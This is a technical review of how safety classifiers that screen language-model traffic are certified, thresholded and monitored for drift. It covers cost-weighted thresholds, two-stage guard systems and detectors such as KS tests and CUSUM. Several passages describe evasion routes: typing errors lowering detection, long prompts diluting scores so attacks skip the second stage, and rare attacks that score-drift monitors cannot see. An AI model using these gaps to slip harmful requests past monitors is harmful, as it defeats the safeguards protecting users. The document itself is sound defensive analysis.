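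Casadio and colleagues combine the two approaches. They alter characters and words, have a language model rephrase whole sentences, embed all the versions and draw a box around the embeddings. In their experiments, these boxes were easier to certify than balls and contained more new rewordings. Training the classifier on the worst points within the boxes improved the results further.

The sentence classifiers in the 2026 competition come from this work. One detects questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical queries. The tools reached a result on all 1,080 boxes, and 61% contained a point that the classifier got wrong. That point may not match any real sentence, so 61% is not the rate at which rewording fools the classifier. For the other 39%, the proof covers every listed version of the sentence and any new one whose embedding lands in the box.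 Running the classifier would have been enough to check the listed versions, so the proof adds information only about new ones.

A box can also include text with a different meaning. Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase a message in which the user says they like chatting to a human and asks "are you one?" One rephrasing was a question about whether someone enjoys conversation, which is no longer a question about robots. A classifier certified to give the original message's verdict throughout a box containing both would misclassify the rephrasing.

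### Boxes around harmful prompts

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, apply certification to classifiers that screen language model traffic. They fine-tuned three language models, BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, to detect harmful content. They passed 10,000 harmful exchanges from ToxiGen through each model and recorded the embeddings just before the final layer.

They defined the harmful region as a box around these embeddings, rotated to fit the data closely. In a second version, they grouped similar embeddings and drew a box around each group. Because the final layer is linear, they could find the lowest score in a box as in the three-feature example, by setting each coordinate to whichever end of its range lowers the score. If that lowest score is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box.

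No classifier passed with either version. Kezins and colleagues tested two thresholds, one that balanced the two kinds of error and one low enough to flag all 100 harmful prompts in a test set. They conclude that all three classifiers have safety holes and that good test results cannot replace formal verification.

The single box could not have passed, because it contains every prompt used to build it and the classifiers miss some of those prompts. The lowest scores among the 10,000 were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, all below both thresholds. Kezins and colleagues present these scores as confirmation that the holes are real, but simply running the classifiers on the same prompts reveals these misses without any proof. The argument is less certain with several boxes, because the grouping method can leave out unusual prompts. The paper gives only one result for each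 set of boxes, so some individual boxes may have passed.

Even a classifier that caught all 10,000 prompts would probably have failed. Suppose the embeddings form a bell-shaped cloud in 768 dimensions, the length of GPT-2's embeddings, and every axis contributes equally to the logit. Along each axis, the most extreme of 10,000 prompts is about 3.85 standard deviations from the average. The worst corner combines all 768 extremes, so its logit is about 107 standard deviations below the average (3.85 · √768). The lowest logit of any actual prompt would be about 3.85 standard deviations below it. Real axes contribute unequally, which reduces the gap, but the corner would still be far from any harmful prompt.

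Passing would not always have been desirable either. GPT-2's single box contained at least 44 of 100 harmless test prompts, so a classifier that flagged everything inside it would have had a false positive rate of at least 44%. Llama's box contained only 23% of new harmful prompts, so a certificate for it would have missed most of the prompts it was meant to cover.

The proof also covers only the final layer. It takes the embeddings as given, so it does not show how the rest of the model responds to a typo or a paraphrase. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they also acknowledge that they cannot turn a failing point in the box back into a prompt.

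Their second approach estimates a probability instead of requiring every point to pass. They fit one or more bell-shaped clouds to the harmful embeddings. The logit of each cloud then follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the share above the threshold logit t is

coverage = 1 − Φ((t − μ) / s)

With several clouds, coverage is the weighted average of their shares. It is an estimate of the true positive rate, so it can be compared with the share of harmful test prompts that each classifier flagged:

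| Classifier | Threshold | Estimated coverage | Harmful test prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 90% | 85 of 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 80% | 100 of 100 |
| BERT | 0.48 | 55% | 86 of 100 |

The estimate is close to the count for GPT-2 but not for the other two. Llama's threshold was the lowest score among the 100 harmful test prompts, so it necessarily flagged all of them. But if that threshold caught only 80% of such prompts, the chance that all 100 would score at least that high would be about two in ten billion. Either the test prompts differ from the 10,000 or the fitted distribution is wrong.

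The fit is a likely cause of the result for Llama. Its embeddings have so many coordinates that Kezins and colleagues had to ignore the correlations between them. In the three-feature example, ignoring a correlation of 0.6 would double the variance of the logit, which puts more of the distribution below the threshold. This does not explain the result for BERT, whose fit included correlations.

Kezins and colleagues describe BERT's coverage as unstable because it rises from 55% to 100% at the lower threshold of 0.13. But at that threshold, BERT also flags 59 of 100 harmless test prompts. Llama's coverage stays at 80% only because both of its thresholds are 0.80, so the comparison does not show that Llama is more stable.

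Counting how many of the 10,000 prompts score above each threshold would make the fitted distribution unnecessary. If the prompts were a random sample of harmful traffic, the count would give the true positive rate to within about one percentage point.

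## Carrying classifier errors through to decisions

A change in a score matters only if it changes what a hospital or company does. If a chatbot blocks messages that score above 0.9, a drop from 0.92 to 0.88 lets through a message it would have blocked, while a drop from 0.80 to 0.20 has no effect. Letting through a request for help with an attack may help a criminal, unless the language model itself refuses, and blocking a harmless question wastes a user's time. Weighting each kind of error by the harm it does lets an evaluator choose a threshold and calculate how much damage a shift does.

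### The threshold with the lowest expected cost

Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct verdicts cost nothing. If an input has probability p of being dangerous, flagging it costs (1 − p) · C_FP on average, and passing it costs p · C_FN. Flagging is cheaper if

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold for flagging a message depends only on how bad a missed attack is relative to a false alarm. If a missed attack is as bad as 400 false alarms, the threshold is 1/401, or about 0.25%, so the company should flag many messages that are very probably harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the similar example of a bank that refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

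The formula also gives the relative weight of misses and false alarms that an existing threshold implies. The sepsis model in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* flagged patients whose risk was above 10%, which treats one missed case as being as bad as nine false alarms. The model's one extra miss and seven extra false alarms per 100 later patients are therefore as bad as 16 false alarms.

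Correct verdicts can have costs too, such as the time a reviewer spends on a true alert. If C_TN and C_TP are the costs of correctly passing and correctly flagging an input, the general threshold is

(C_FP − C_TN) / (C_FP − C_TN + C_FN − C_TP)

All four costs must use the same baseline. Elkan criticizes a well-known German loan dataset because it assigns a cost of 1 unit to refusing a good customer and no cost to refusing a bad one, although the bank has the same amount of money after either refusal.

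Both formulas require a calibrated score. A guard model whose confidence is wrong by 14 percentage points on average cannot distinguish a risk of 0.25% from one of 2%. Developers of such models can instead use labelled validation data to find the threshold with the lowest total loss from errors.

### When dangerous inputs become more or less common

A score is calibrated for a particular share of dangerous inputs. If that share changes from π to π′, Bayes' theorem multiplies every input's odds of being dangerous by the same factor, which adds a constant to the logit:

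new logit = old logit + ln(π′ / (1 − π′)) − ln(π / (1 − π))

The table applies this to a classifier calibrated on data that are half dangerous. A miss again costs as much as 400 false alarms.

| Share of dangerous inputs in use | Added to the logit | True risk at a score of 0.95 | Score above which flagging is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| 0.5% | −5.29 | 8.7% | 0.33 |
| 0.1% | −6.91 | 1.9% | 0.71 |

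If attacks rise from 0.1% to 0.5% of messages, the company can either add 1.61 to every corrected logit or keep the original scores and lower their threshold from 0.71 to 0.33, with the same verdicts. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives another example, in which a classifier trained on balanced classes is used on data with four times as many positives as negatives, and its threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

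*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) reports that thresholds tuned on development data did not carry over to data with a different share of positive cases. Recalibrating the scores for the new share and then choosing the more probable class gave the best possible accuracy at every share tested.

The correction is exact only for a pure label shift, as Elkan states. It would be inaccurate for the older sepsis patients described earlier, because older patients without sepsis also scored higher than younger patients without it. The correction also requires the new share, π′. *Inference with generalizable classifier predictions* (2021) describes estimating π′ without labels by trying many values and choosing the one that matches the average of the resulting corrected scores.

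### A million messages a day

Suppose a chatbot receives a million messages a day, 0.1% of them harmful, and its classifier flags 1% of the harmless ones. Suppose the classifier's true positive rate then falls from 97.4% to 85.4%, the drop David and colleagues measured when they added typing errors.

| Per day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught | 974 | 854 |
| Harmful messages missed | 26 | 146 |
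| False alarms | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| Total alerts | 10,964 | 10,844 |
| Precision | 8.9% | 7.9% |
| Cost, with a miss equal to 400 false alarms | 20,390 | 68,390 |

Misses rise more than fivefold and the cost more than triples, but total alerts fall by only 1.1%. Even with steady traffic, the daily count would vary by about 105 alerts by chance (the square root of 10,964), so a fall of 120 would be easy to overlook. A rise in the false positive rate from 1% to 1.012% would cancel out that fall.

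Precision is not much more helpful. Reviewers would need to label about 12,000 alerts from before the shift and another 12,000 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 8.9% to 7.9%. Checking messages that the classifier passed is even less helpful, because only about one in 6,800 of them is harmful after the shift, so a random sample of 1,000 would usually contain none.

A dashboard should therefore show the true positive rate on known harmful messages that staff send through the system at regular intervals. Of 500 such messages, the classifier would miss about 13 before the shift and 73 after it. But the test messages have to change in the same way as real ones. If staff always type them correctly, the dashboard will keep showing about 13 misses while real users' harmful messages with typing errors get past the classifier.

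The example assumes that every harmful message contains the errors. David and colleagues cite an estimate that over 40% of real messages to language models contain typing errors or grammatical noise. If 40% of the harmful messages had errors as damaging as those in the test, the classifier would miss about 74 a day.

### Sampling plausible shifts

Nobody knows in advance which shift will occur, so a single before-and-after comparison is not enough. Monte Carlo propagation draws many shifts at random from a plausible range, applies each to the same stored test cases, and runs the changed cases through the classifier, the threshold and whatever action follows. This gives a distribution of losses across the shifts. Because the test cases stay the same, the evaluator can also count how many decisions change.

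Five equally likely shifts are enough to show the method. We assume that the logits of harmless and harmful messages follow bell curves of equal width, placed to give the classifier the rates in the "before" column above. Within each shift, all logits move by the same number of standard deviations.

| Shift | False alarms per day | Misses per day | Cost | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
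| −0.6 | 1,700 | 90 | 37,600 | 0.8% |
| −0.3 | 4,300 | 50 | 24,400 | 0.6% |
| 0 | 10,000 | 26 | 20,400 | 0 |
| +0.3 | 21,400 | 12 | 26,300 | 1.1% |
| +0.6 | 42,100 | 5 | 44,300 | 3.2% |

The average shift is zero, but the average cost is 30,600, 50% more than with no shift. With a well-chosen threshold, a shift in either direction raises the cost, so testing only the average shift would miss this increase. The share of changed decisions can also be misleading if the evaluator does not calculate it separately for each class. At a shift of −0.6, 0.8% of all decisions change, but 6.4% of decisions on harmful messages change.

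A real analysis would use thousands of draws and base the shifts on measurements, such as how much past model updates changed the average and spread. It should also vary the share of dangerous cases and the cost ratio, since both are usually guesses. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) sets up the evaluation of medical classifiers this way, with a parameter for the relative cost of the two errors and a probability distribution over the conditions of use.

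*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) fixed a confidence threshold at which a text classifier answered 80% of the development cases, then applied that threshold to 200 test sets with randomly shifted class shares. Under moderate shifts, the share of cases answered and the error rate stayed close to their original values on average. The texts came from the same source, so this result does not show how well the threshold would work on new kinds of text.

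### What the Gemini error weights imply

Kramár and colleagues weighted the false-alarm rate on everyday traffic by 50 and the missed-attack rate by 5. Because these weights apply to rates, and harmless messages vastly outnumber attacks, a single miss can count for more than a single false alarm despite its smaller weight. In a million messages with 1,000 attacks, one miss adds 5/1,000 to the weighted sum and one false alarm adds 50/999,000, so a miss counts as much as about 100 false alarms.

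That ratio falls as attacks become more common, from about 1,000 when 0.01% of messages are attacks to about 10 when 1% are. If attacks become ten times as common and a developer keeps the same weights, the developer is unintentionally treating each attack as a tenth as serious as before.

Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, and raised it to 5 because the miss rates were extremely high. Their results for the selected probe show how much the choice matters:

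| Weight on missed attacks | False alarms on everyday traffic | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21% | 16.7% | 10.0% | 39% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26% |

In the million-message example with short attacks, using the lower weight would prevent about 4,900 false alarms a day but result in 81 more missed attacks, or about 60 fewer false alarms per additional miss. This is worthwhile if a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, as a weight of 1 implies, but not if it is as bad as 100, as a weight of 5 implies.

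The weight of 2 on false alarms for legitimate security questions did not affect the choice of threshold, because the validation data contained no such questions. The selected probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of short legitimate security questions. If these grew from 1% to 10% of harmless traffic, the overall false positive rate would rise from 0.76% to 1.3%, increasing false alarms from about 7,600 to 13,000 a day. A low weight on a rare kind of message is no longer appropriate when that kind becomes common.

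### Two-stage systems under shift

In the two-threshold system for Gemini, messages with middling scores go to Gemini 2.5 Flash. To choose the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start by sending every message to Flash. They then assign messages to the probe from both ends of the score range, at each step extending whichever end adds the least error per Flash call avoided. This sometimes reduces the error, because the probe can be right where Flash is wrong.

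The best combination had a lower weighted error than the probe or Flash alone. The probe deferred about 8% of messages, or about 3% according to an appendix. The gain is uncertain because the error bars overlap and the researchers used test data to pick the best combination.

To calculate error bars, Kramár and colleagues approximate the system's error as the average of the two components' errors, weighted by the share of messages each handles. With errors of 2.64% for the probe and 2.04% for Flash, this gives 2.59%, which is worse than Flash alone and contradicts the measured result. The approximation treats deferred messages as typical, but they are the ones on which the probe is least reliable. An evaluator estimating how a shift affects the system's decisions should therefore run each message through both stages instead of averaging their error rates.

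#### Attacks that never reach the second stage

If a shift pushes an attack's score below the lower threshold, the system never passes the attack to the language model. Long prompts could easily cause this. Flash on its own missed only 6% of the attacks hidden in long prompts, but in a two-stage system with the simple averaging probe, dilution would probably give most of these attacks the same low scores as ordinary traffic, so they would never reach Flash.

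Suppose that, with the bell curves from the previous example, the probe defers 8% of harmless messages to the language model, flags the highest-scoring 0.1% and passes the rest, and that the language model catches 90% of the attacks it receives. Of 1,000 attacks, the probe flags 881, defers 117 and passes 2, so the system catches 986. If the attacks' logits fall by two standard deviations, the probe flags 206, defers 602 and passes 192, so the system catches 748. Even with a perfect language model, it would catch only 808. The total number of deferred messages rises by only 0.6%, so the shift barely shows in the language model's workload.

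#### Too many messages for the second stage

A shift in ordinary traffic can cause the opposite problem of too many deferrals. If the logits of all messages rise by half a standard deviation, the probe defers 18% of harmless messages instead of 8%, or 180,000 a day instead of 80,000. The company can review only 100,000, so it has to decide what to do with the other 80,000. Passing them unread would let through about 20 attacks, blocking them would turn away nearly 80,000 harmless messages, and queueing them would make users wait. The company should choose before the overload occurs, because otherwise the software's default behaviour will apply.

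How much a flood of escalations raises the total cost depends on how much the first stage costs to run. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system that Anthropic tested for requests about weapons of mass destruction. The first stage is a language model about a third as large as the second, and it can pass an exchange or escalate it, but not refuse it. It escalates about 10% of traffic and accounts for about 77% of the total cost, so doubling the escalated share would raise the cost by only about 23%. The same change would nearly double the cost of the Gemini system, because its probe costs almost nothing.

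Because the first stage doesn't refuse anything, Cunningham and colleagues could set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal test data. This protects against attacks like those in the data, but a new kind of attack that scores low would still pass without a second check.

### Fixed thresholds, review bands, abstention and re-tuning

The next table compares four set-ups on the same bell curves. Attack scores either stay the same, fall by 0.9 standard deviations (which reproduces the drop from typing errors) or fall by 2. The table assumes that the language model wrongly flags 1% of the harmless messages it receives.

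| Set-up | Caught of 1,000: no shift | Fall of 0.9 | Fall of 2 | False alarms per day | Calls to second stage per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold, 1% false positives | 974 | 854 | 477 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Threshold lowered to 5% false positives | 996 | 959 | 734 | 50,000 | 0 |
| Review band, 8% deferred | 986 | 940 | 748 | 1,800 | 80,000 |
| Review band, 16% deferred | 988 | 954 | 830 | 2,600 | 160,000 |

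The second row is within a percentage point of what David and colleagues measured at that false positive rate, both with and without typing errors, so the bell curves are a reasonable approximation there.

A fixed threshold needs no maintenance, and auditors can easily reproduce its decisions. But it fails whenever the classifier's scores shift, even if the classifier still ranks inputs as well as before.

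Re-tuning the threshold corrects a uniform shift in the scores with almost no downside, but involves a much worse trade-off if the ranking has deteriorated. In David and colleagues' data, lowering the threshold to flag 5% of harmless messages would catch 113 more of the 1,000 mistyped attacks and add about 40,000 false alarms, or 350 for each additional catch. For correctly typed attacks, it would add 1,900 false alarms for each additional catch. If missing an attack is 400 times as bad as a false alarm, the lower threshold would be worthwhile during the shift but do more harm than good as soon as the shift ended. Re-tuning also requires recent cases, and if the only labelled ones come from alerts, the evaluator cannot measure what the new threshold would miss.

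Widening the review band helps mainly after a shift. Going from 8% to 16% adds 80,000 calls a day. It catches only about two more attacks without a shift, but 82 more after the larger shift. The wider band fails if attacks fall below it or if the second-stage model has the same weakness as the probe. Messages with errors in every second word, for example, can weaken both a probe and a language model's own refusals.

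Abstention means that the classifier gives no verdict on uncertain cases and leaves them to a person. If a review costs R and the reviewer is always right, it is the cheapest option when

R / C_FN < p < 1 − R / C_FP

If a miss is as bad as 400 false alarms and a review is a tenth as bad as one false alarm, abstention sends every message with a risk between 0.025% and 90% to human review. A chatbot would produce too many of these for people to handle. At one minute each, 80,000 reviews a day would take about 1,300 hours. Abstention is more practical in a hospital, where a doctor sees every patient anyway.

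Abstaining on low-confidence cases helps only if those cases are more likely to be wrong, and a shift can make this untrue. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested this on artificial data and on tissue images from a hospital system that had supplied no training data. As the shifts in the artificial data grew, the classifiers' choices of which cases to answer fell further short of the best possible, and they made more confident errors on the cases they did answer. Temperature scaling improved calibration but did not help select the right cases, because it barely changed their ranking by confidence.

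### Shifts that changed decisions

The best-documented change in real decisions involved the sepsis alarm during the first wave of Covid-19. Wong and colleagues counted 953 alerts a day across 24 hospitals three weeks before the first Covid-19 cases and 1,363 three weeks after, a rise of 43%, while the number of patients fell by 35%. At the old rate of alerts per patient, the remaining patients would have set off about 620 a day. The University of Michigan responded by switching its alerts off for every patient, including those for whom the alarm was still right. The study has no accuracy figures, so it cannot show whether that was the better choice.

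Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, give fuller figures on a shift that would have changed decisions. They ran Google's mammography system at 12 British screening sites in 2023 and 2024, using thresholds they had set on images from about 2016, and did not show its results to doctors.

| | AI recall rate | First human reader |
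|---|---|---|
| Service 1, original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Service 2, original threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Service 1, new threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2, new threshold | 10% | 4.7% |

With the original thresholds, the system would have recalled about 440 of 3,678 women for further tests, while the first human reader recalled about 175. Its AUC was 0.98, the same as on the old images, so an evaluator who looked only at the AUC would have missed the problem. Kelly and colleagues suggest several causes, including newer X-ray machines, human readers who recalled fewer women, and a different mix of cases. In the older data, the system had already recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer machine and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor.

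They reset the thresholds after about two weeks. Cancer outcomes take months or years to establish, so they used the recall rate as a guide, aiming for no more than two percentage points above the first reader's rate. Service 1 reached that target, but service 2 remained more than five points above. The two services found only 73 cancers during the whole trial, too few to measure how many the stricter thresholds would have missed. In routine use, a second human opinion would have settled many of the disagreements, so some would have taken up doctors' time instead of causing unnecessary recalls. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares six studies in which the change in recall ranged from −21% to +13%, and attributes the differences to thresholds and the handling of disagreements, not to the algorithm.

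A Swiss study shows the limits of re-tuning. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, tested one commercial algorithm on 22,673 mammograms from three makes of machine. They chose the threshold that maximized the sum of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. Because the data contained only 130 cancers, this choice gives one missed cancer the same weight as 173 false alarms.

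With a single threshold, the algorithm flagged 23.5% of mammograms from the Siemens machines but only 5.0% of those from the Philips machines, where it missed 12 of 35 cancers. Separate thresholds reduced the total share flagged from 18.6% to 12.7% and raised the number of cancers caught from 109 to 111, but the algorithm still missed 8 of the 35 cancers on the Philips machines. Blum and colleagues conclude that some machines may have to be used without the algorithm. They chose and tested the thresholds on the same mammograms, so the gains in practice would probably be smaller.

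Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes a deliberate re-tuning of content moderation. The company raised the thresholds of its automated systems, switched some of them off and added more review before removals. Mistaken removals in the United States fell by half within a quarter, while the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributes the rise partly to its effort to make fewer mistakes and partly to users sharing more such content, but does not say how much each contributed.

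A software bug can have a similar effect even when no one changes the thresholds. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug more than doubled the company's false positives for a "very brief period" at the end of 2025. The report does not give the number of posts Meta wrongly removed.

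## Monitoring for shift after deployment

The British mammography trial found its threshold problem within about two weeks because a human reader also looked at every image. Few classifiers have such a comparison. A chatbot company learns the right answer only for messages that someone reviews, so it has to rely mostly on monitoring data that doesn't require labels. It can then use alarms from that monitoring to decide when to pay for labels.

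### Signals that need no labels

The simplest signals to monitor are properties of the inputs, such as message length, language or the share of messages that contain code. An alarm based on these is easy to explain, but a change in them may not affect the classifier.

Embeddings contain more information. A common measure of change in them is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a similarity that is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

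MMD² = average similarity within the old set + average similarity within the new set − 2 · average similarity between the two sets

The result is close to zero if both sets come from the same population.

Scores are easier to test for shift than input features, because each input has only one score, and they determine the verdict. The monitoring software must count a missing score as a failure, since a reasoning model used as a judge can reach its token limit before it writes a score. A second model can also estimate how likely each verdict is to be wrong.

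All of these signals can change while accuracy stays the same. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) points out that monitors built to detect any shift raise false alarms when the shift is harmless. A pure concept shift causes the opposite problem, missed failures. In simulations in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), it changed none of the label-free measures.

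Averages over all traffic can also hide a change in a small, important part of it. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tracked five signals for a toxic-comment classifier and found that safety-related signals revealed risks that a measure of the overall text missed. However, it calculated one of these signals, attacks on people's identity, from human annotations and another, the share of toxic comments missed, from the true labels. A live system would need substitutes for those annotations and labels.

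### A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on recent scores

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test is a standard way to compare two sets of scores. The monitor stores reference scores from a period when the classifier worked well. It also keeps a sliding window of the latest scores, dropping the oldest whenever a new one arrives. If F(x) is the share of scores at or below x, the test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

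D = max over x of |F_window(x) − F_reference(x)|

Suppose the ten reference scores are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.12, 0.30 and 0.70. The ten scores in the window, sorted, are 0.04, 0.07, 0.15, 0.22, 0.35, 0.41, 0.48, 0.66, 0.74 and 0.81.

| x | Reference scores at or below x | Window scores at or below x | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 30% | 0% | 0.3 |
| 0.06 | 50% | 10% | 0.4 |
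| 0.12 | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| 0.30 | 90% | 40% | 0.5 |
| 0.70 | 100% | 80% | 0.2 |

D is 0.6. If nothing had changed, two sets of ten scores would differ by at least that much about 5% of the time. When a message with a score of 0.77 arrives and the oldest score, 0.07, drops out, D rises to 0.7, which would happen by chance only 1.2% of the time. With 100 scores in each set, a D of about 0.19 is enough to reach the 5% level.

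Apart from chance variation, D can't exceed the share of traffic that has changed. If 5% of messages are of a new kind and the rest haven't changed, D is at most 0.05, whatever scores the new messages get. A window of 100 scores can therefore reliably detect a change only if the change affects roughly a fifth of the traffic or more.

This is a serious limitation when attacks are rare. In the earlier example of a million messages a day, 0.1% of them harmful, D would rise by at most 0.001 even if every harmful message scored zero. A rise that small would be significant at the 5% level only with about 3.7 million scores in each set, and by then ordinary changes in traffic would probably have set off the alarm. The test is useful for detecting large volumes of new kinds of traffic, but it can't replace the known harmful messages that staff send through the system to check the true positive rate.

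### Which detector works best

In *Failing Loudly* (2018), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared methods for detecting shift, and much later work builds on their comparison. They altered two collections of small images by adding noise, rotating images or removing part of a category, then applied each method to samples of 10 to 10,000 images from the altered collections. The table gives the share of shifts that each method detected.

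| Data tested | 100 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, KS test on each | 36% | 72% |
| The classifier's own outputs, KS test on each | 47% | 79% |
| A new classifier trained to tell old images from new | 21% | 67% |

The classifier's own outputs worked best overall for detecting shift, and every deployed classifier already produces them. However, this method detected only 14% of small shifts with 100 images and 54% with 10,000. These classifiers gave ten outputs per image, one for each category, so shifts may be harder to detect with a safety classifier that gives a single score.

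Some detected shifts were harmless. In one, objects were photographed from new angles, but the classifier still recognized them. To estimate the harm from a shift, Rabanser and colleagues labelled the images that looked most typical of the new data and measured the classifier's accuracy on them. This takes far fewer labels than a full evaluation, but it can overstate the harm because those images may be harder to classify than the rest.

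### Repeated tests and false alarms

A 5% significance level applies to a single test. Over thirty independent daily tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Sliding windows overlap, so their results are correlated and false alarms accumulate more slowly. Testing many features at once further increases the chance of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which controls false alarms but makes small shifts harder to detect.

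Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data in which nothing changed. The population stability index, a popular measure in credit scoring, sorts values into ten bins and sums (q − p) · ln(q/p) over them, where p and q are a bin's old and new shares. With the usual limit of 0.2, it raised an alarm on all 30 days when each day had 50 inputs, on 29 days with 100 inputs and on 1.6 days with 200. The index averages about 9/n for n inputs by chance alone, which is 0.18 for 50 inputs and 0.045 for 200, so one limit cannot suit both sample sizes.

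The KS test raised an alarm on fewer than one day in 30, although even one test a day at the 5% level would be expected to raise one on 1.5 days by chance. Singh also reports that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the KS counts in the paper's tables are identical with and without it. The stability index result is easier to trust because the arithmetic explains it.

A better limit accounts for the length of monitoring. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams without shift, recorded the highest D in each, and set the limit at the 97th percentile of those values. About 3% of such streams should then trigger a false alarm. With only 50 streams, though, the limit depends on the two or three highest values, and it holds only for streams of the same length.

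Another approach treats monitoring as a series of bets. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each new score that the average has changed. If it hasn't, the bets are fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. The proof requires the exact average of the reference scores. When Leong estimated it from 500 scores, the false alarm rate in simulated streams rose from at most 0.8% to between 1.0% and 4.5%. When both methods had the same reference scores, the KS test was faster, with a mean delay of 27.5 inputs compared with 35.7 for the betting method.

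### Results on four safety classifiers

Leong tested the KS monitor on Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and two small text classifiers with 86 million parameters each. Every stream began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 prompts of one new kind: paraphrased harmful requests, requests in Singlish (a Singaporean form of English), requests inside long texts, published jailbreak prompts, or prompts with machine-optimized suffixes. Leong ran each combination of classifier and prompt kind with 20 random seeds and with windows of 100 and 200 scores, for a total of 800 runs.

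The monitor succeeded in 694 runs (86.8%), meaning that it raised an alarm after the shift and none in a matching stream without a shift. It never missed a shift completely. In the other 106 runs, it raised an alarm too early or in the stream without a shift.

With a window of 100 inputs, the mean detection delay was 39.7 inputs. By then, new prompts made up about 40% of the window, which fits the rule that D cannot exceed the share of changed traffic. The delay varied with both the classifier and the shift. Detecting paraphrases took 28 inputs with one of the small classifiers and 86 with ShieldGemma, so a limit tuned on one classifier may not suit another.

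Leong warns that the experiment measures how well the monitor detects a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. The prompts before the change were harmless and most of those after it were harmful. A perfect classifier would therefore give the new prompts much higher scores and set off the alarm, while one that missed all the harmful prompts might score them as low as before and cause no alarm. The alarm could also go off without harmful text. The software cut every prompt to 1,000 characters, which left only harmless text in two thirds of the long ones, yet the mean delay for this group was just 25 to 47 inputs.

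False alarms occurred in 2.0% to 9.5% of the 500-prompt streams without a shift, depending on the classifier. A company that tested a million messages a day in such streams would get 40 to 190 false alarms a day. It would need to test a sample of its traffic or use much longer windows.

The harmless prompts in those streams all came from one dataset. When Leong mixed in conversations, code and creative writing for one of the small classifiers, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the limit using the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. Real traffic could cause more false alarms than this test did, because the test left out every harmless prompt that the classifier scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative writing.

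For small but lasting changes, a cumulative sum (CUSUM) is more sensitive than a window. It adds up how far each score is above the reference average, in standard deviations z, after subtracting an allowance k:

new sum = max(0, old sum + z − k)

The CUSUM's running sum stays near zero when scores are ordinary, but a steady rise in scores makes it grow until it reaches the alarm limit. In a simulation with k = 0.5, the CUSUM detected a change affecting 4% of the traffic after about 930 inputs, whereas the KS test needed a change affecting 20%. On mixed harmless traffic, one run of the CUSUM gave false alarms in nearly every stream and another in only 6.6% of streams. Leong did not resolve the difference.

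The MMD test on embeddings detected all 120 shifts it was tried on, whatever their kind, as soon as its window was full. It therefore works as a yes-or-no signal that the embeddings have changed.

### Conformal prediction under shift

After an alarm, a system can become more cautious while it waits for labels. Conformal prediction does this by replacing the single verdict with a set of possible labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The developer takes n labelled cases and computes for each

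nonconformity = 1 − the score the classifier gave to the correct label

The cutoff is the 271st of the 300 nonconformity values in ascending order, since 0.9 · (n + 1) rounds up to 271. The set for a new input includes every label whose nonconformity is at or below the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.65, a message with a score of 0.9 gets only the label "unsafe", since "safe" has a nonconformity of 0.9. A message with a score of 0.5 gets both labels, so the system sends it to a reviewer.

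The 90% guarantee holds only if new inputs come from the same population as the labelled cases. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) explains that weighting can restore the guarantee under a covariate shift. Each labelled case gets a weight w, calculated as in the reweighting of test data. The cutoff is then the point below which 90% of the total weight lies. The total must include the new input's weight, according to the formula in *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025).

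The developer has to estimate these weights. Leong trained a logistic regression to tell old embeddings from new ones and used its odds as weights, limited to between 0.1 and 10. For three of the four classifiers, every weight ended up at 0.1. The embeddings had 768 to 4,096 coordinates but there were only a few hundred inputs, so the regression could separate the two groups perfectly and gave every old case near-zero odds of being new. Equal weights leave the cutoff almost unchanged, so the correction had almost no effect, and it produced no error message.

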